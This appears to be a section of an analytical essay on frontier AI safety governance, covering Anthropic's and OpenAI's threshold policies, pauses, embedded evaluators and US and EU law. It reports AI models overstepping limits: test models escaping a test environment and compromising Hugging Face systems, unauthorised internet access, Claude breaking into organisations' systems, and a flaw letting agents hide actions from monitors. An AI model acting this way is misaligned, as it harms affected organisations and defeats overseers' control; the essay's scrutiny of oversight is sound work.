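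No formula can justify more confidence than the evidence supports. If the assessor starts with even odds, the expected chance of failure after *r* tests without a failure is 1/(*r* + 2), so getting that chance down to one in a million still takes about a million tests. For a frontier model, many of the inputs would also be experts' guesses, including the guess that two sources are independent. The method is most useful for showing which guesses the conclusion depends on, so that reviewers can concentrate on them.

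### Which claims are within reach?

The claims a developer might want to make about a model above a capability threshold range from easy to hopeless:

| Claim | Best evidence | Can it support the claim now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests | Several thousand ordinary conversations | Yes |
| Safeguards stop 99% of known kinds of attack | Several hundred varied attacks, with careful grading | Yes, until attackers change their methods |
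| Staff would notice and stop a known kind of misbehaviour within an hour | Drills with planted misbehaviour | Yes, for the kinds planted |
| The model cannot get out of a sealed test system | Design checks, break-out attempts and some formal proof | Fairly well, apart from human error and unknown flaws |
| The model has no hidden harmful goal | Behaviour, training history and interpretability | Only with moderate confidence |
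| The yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 | All of the above | No |

A developer can support a stronger safety claim about a model far below the threshold, because the tests would have to be very wrong for the model to be dangerous. Above the threshold, nobody can currently tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. A regulator that required either figure and was honest about the evidence would have to refuse wide release of such a model.

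It might still permit narrower use, which lets developers do more to limit the risk if their safety argument is wrong. In the earlier example, the safety case had a 1% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 1%. Suppose the developer keeps the model on isolated computers, with a few supervised users and staff who can shut it down. If that lowers the risk in the unsound case to 1 in 10,000, the total falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000. The new figure needs its own supporting argument, but that argument is mainly about networks, locks and staff, which engineers understand much better than a model's goals. The developer would give up most of the model's commercial value.

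## Have developers' own threshold rules held, and who can check them?

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have published policies, before any law required them to, that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model reaches one. These policies are the closest thing to a trial of the AI rule, although each company writes its own policy, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the text.

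### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic could not train or release a model without the safeguards for its level, which implied a temporary halt if its models improved faster than its precautions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

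Anthropic had trouble following its own rule from the start. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation methods out of others. The policy also required a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the tests in one field were not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic said its methods could not predict abilities that far ahead with any confidence. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal and changed the policy to allow six months between tests instead of three.

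The longer interval gave testers time to do better work, but it also let models improve more between tests. The warning should therefore have been set to trigger at a lower level of capability, but Anthropic had just admitted that it could not calculate how much lower.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking a different promise that day. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, before training an ASL-3 model. When it released Opus 4, its policy contained capability thresholds for the next level but no detailed warning tests. A spokesperson replied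 that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic complied with the policy in force at the release because it had already removed the 2023 promise.

By early 2026 the threshold for AI research was causing more serious problems. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the main risks from a misaligned model.

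Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. The duty to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready is now only a recommendation, so Anthropic no longer has to follow it when its rivals don't. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic makes a much narrower promise to delay if it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. In place of the old duty, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review.

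Anthropic explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, its announcement of the new policy. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. For example, a model might pass the quick tests for biology, and still no one could say whether it was dangerous. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It had also hoped that its policy would be a template for legislation, but governments had moved slowly.

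The argument about rivals is the strongest of these, for the reasons given earlier about developers that wait alone. The argument about ambiguity is weaker, because Anthropic had already responded to an ambiguous result for Opus 4 by adding safeguards, and ambiguity doesn't explain why the company should be free to go ahead.

Critics called version 3 a broken promise. Anthropic had said it would stop under certain conditions, and it withdrew that commitment while it was struggling to show that those conditions had not been met. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, is more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company will not keep, and it welcomes the roadmap and the Risk Reports, though both rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their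 own policies.

People had relied on Anthropic's promise, though GovAI is right that an empty promise is worth little. Amodei himself says that candidates chose employers partly for their safety policies. Legislators could also cite the policy as evidence that companies were prepared to stop. The critics' charge seems fair to me in substance, even though Anthropic announced the change openly and had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

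Anthropic has revised its thresholds three times since then. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it clarified that compressing two years of AI progress into one meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. That is probably a higher bar, because progress also depends on computation for experiments, so doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress. Anthropic also made explicit in that version that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit. It revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May and the one for automated research again on 8 July, both times "to better track the threat model of concern".

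The July revision came a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, and four months before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic may well have needed a better definition. It publishes a marked-up copy of each version, so anyone can see what changed, but no regulator had to agree to the changes.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

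In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI stopped some work in its research clusters. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from early tests of an unreleased model, Astra, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

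OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at "Critical".

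The threshold therefore influenced OpenAI's decision, and the company acted on doubt without waiting for proof. But the incident influenced the decision too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, yet in its own announcement it gave both the incident and the Astra results as the reasons for urgency. Nobody can say whether the early test results would have been enough without the embarrassing failure a few weeks earlier. The pause was also partial, since some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new requirements.

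OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff reviewed individual jobs to decide which could safely restart. The requirements depended on the job. Jobs that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, so that one breach would not open a route to the internet or other internal networks. Engineers can check requirements like these. The largest run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, but OpenAI did not publish how much evidence would be enough.

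OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when the system detects worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a small precautionary rule with a clear default, something most of the legislative proposals lack.

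On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that its task did not authorise. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

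OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. No capability threshold was involved. Before resuming on 1 October, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, using code and hints from researchers. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network security.

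OpenAI had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That finding doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy routes that the monitors would detect, and in September detection did not lead to a quick stop. OpenAI says it added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the September access, and it accepts that future models may find other gaps. OpenAI decided on its own to resume training.

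On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), published a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

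The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November are more regular. Before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, reviewers consider whether its combined protections are sufficient for its abilities and the access it will have. Because the reviews happen at fixed points, they take place even if no test has shown that the model crossed a threshold. This removes one weakness of threshold rules, under which a model gets no review if tests miss a capability.

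OpenAI's description is less definite about who decides. The company says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it does not promise that either body will examine every decision. It also does not specify a level of risk at which a model would fail.

### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause as OpenAI had. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. Yet three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. On 30 November, it announced its own delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model.

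According to the Associated Press, Amodei said that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He called six weeks substantial in such a close race. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the delay, and Anthropic has not published what progress would satisfy the company.

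Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software engineer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also found that the company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the filing for its share sale. The filing listed the delay among the risk factors, as a possible cost, five weeks before it was presented to the public as an act of responsibility. The commentary accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a better reason to believe in the delay than the essay is.

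According to the same commentary, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. So companies do sometimes accept losing ground to competitors. The table lists what prompted the main decisions.

| Decision | What the company did | What prompted it | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | A threshold it could not rule out | Safeguards in place at release |
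| OpenAI, August 2026 | Paused some work on Astra and two weeks of reinforcement learning; held its largest run | A threshold it could not rule out, and an incident | Security requirements; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Stopped frontier training and internal use for 11 days | An incident | Repairs after its own break-out tests |
| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Discretion, after poor results in alignment tests | None; it cancelled the release |
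| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Discretion | Anthropic's own satisfaction |

Thresholds played a part in two of the five decisions, and in both the company acted because it could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Thresholds worked best where the response was to add safeguards. The only complete stop to frontier training followed an incident. A company that waits for an incident before stopping is not following a precautionary rule, which is meant to operate before anything goes wrong. The discretionary decisions were cautious, but a company with discretion can also decide against caution, as OpenAI did when it released Astra even though its testers could not tell whether it was safe.

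### What other companies have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have unusually detailed policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025, scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They gave 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, and supported each with quotations and reasons.

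Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices. Policies were weakest on finding risks that nobody had thought of, where most companies scored close to zero. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

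The researchers held that a company's policy should commit it to pausing development or deployment if it cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level, and to staying paused until it can. Most policies made no clear commitment of this kind. They used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as a pause, and often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

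The researchers judged whether each company's documents contained a commitment, but could not judge whether the company would keep it or carry it out well. Anthropic's policy scored highest, but about two months later the company withdrew the policy's central commitment in version 3. A high score is some evidence that a company has thought about what it would do, but poor evidence of what it will do when stopping becomes expensive.

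### Evaluators inside the companies

To check whether a company followed its policy, an outsider needs to see its internal tests, logs and decisions. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies give evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Six staff from the outside evaluator METR now work inside Anthropic with company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what was removed. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR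 team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information, but can publish without approval and challenge redactions. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the bottom tier. Anthropic therefore controls publication of the outside review of the danger that comes closest to mass murder, although the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

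Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. METR has similar access but less authority, because a bank inspector works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish. Redactions can also remove much of what METR publishes, as they did in its report on AI research.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

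- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run;
- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it;
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training;
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

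Apollo's terms are the best documented. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case needs sub-claims like these, and Apollo did not write the case it is checking.

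Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo is also limited in publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

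Apollo also has limited freedom to find such an engineer. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

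Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation chooses which staff the assessors deal with and, in many cases, approves the members of their teams. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article cites are public. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices and their work valuable, but still concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Both judgments are right. The assessors have much better access than outsiders had a year ago, but not the access an employee has.

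Time is another constraint. When two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the July incident, they had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Longer stays will help, but the amount of material grows with the number of agents a company runs. Evaluators who must use AI agents for the analysis also need some reason to trust those agents.

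The companies also choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an arrangement. Neither METR nor any of OpenAI's assessors can stop a company from proceeding with a model.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules affect frontier developers in Europe and the United States. They differ in whether a developer must demonstrate safety before proceeding or need only disclose what it is doing.

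| | Legal force | Main demand | Demonstration before a gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding; the code is a voluntary way to comply | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and proceed only if they are acceptable | Partly: the developer must satisfy itself, but needs no permission |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No, disclosure |
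| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No, disclosure |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Independent assessment of safety controls | No |

The EU comes closest to a precautionary rule. Developers that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria and a report on each model. They decide for themselves whether a model's risk is acceptable, and they can release it without the Office's approval of the report. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw a model.

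SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and to report serious incidents to the state. The law does not set a required level of safety, but a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

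Legal enforcement turns a company's promises into duties, which gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for continuing past a threshold if it committed to pausing there, but not if it said only that it "may consider" pausing. Both leading companies have written separate documents for the law. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU alongside its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. An innocent explanation is that a legal document needs precise terms, while a research policy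 changes often. Either way, California may not be able to enforce the policies that contain the best-known promises.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act in December 2025, negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee them.

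In the White House Accord of September 2026, which has no legal force, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations. OpenAI cites the Accord as one reason for its four assessors. Reuters reported in December that the companies have until the end of the year to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. If an auditor finds that a company's controls are bad, the Accord does not require the company to stop while it improves them.

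California also sued OpenAI, in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI could lose money if the state wins. A lawsuit can punish carelessness and may deter it, but it begins after the harm, and the government again has the burden of proving wrongdoing.

None of these American measures would have required OpenAI to stop training on 20 September, unless OpenAI had promised to do so in its own legal framework. In Europe, whether it had to stop would have depended on whether OpenAI itself judged the remaining risk acceptable. It could lawfully have fixed the fault that afternoon and continued the run.
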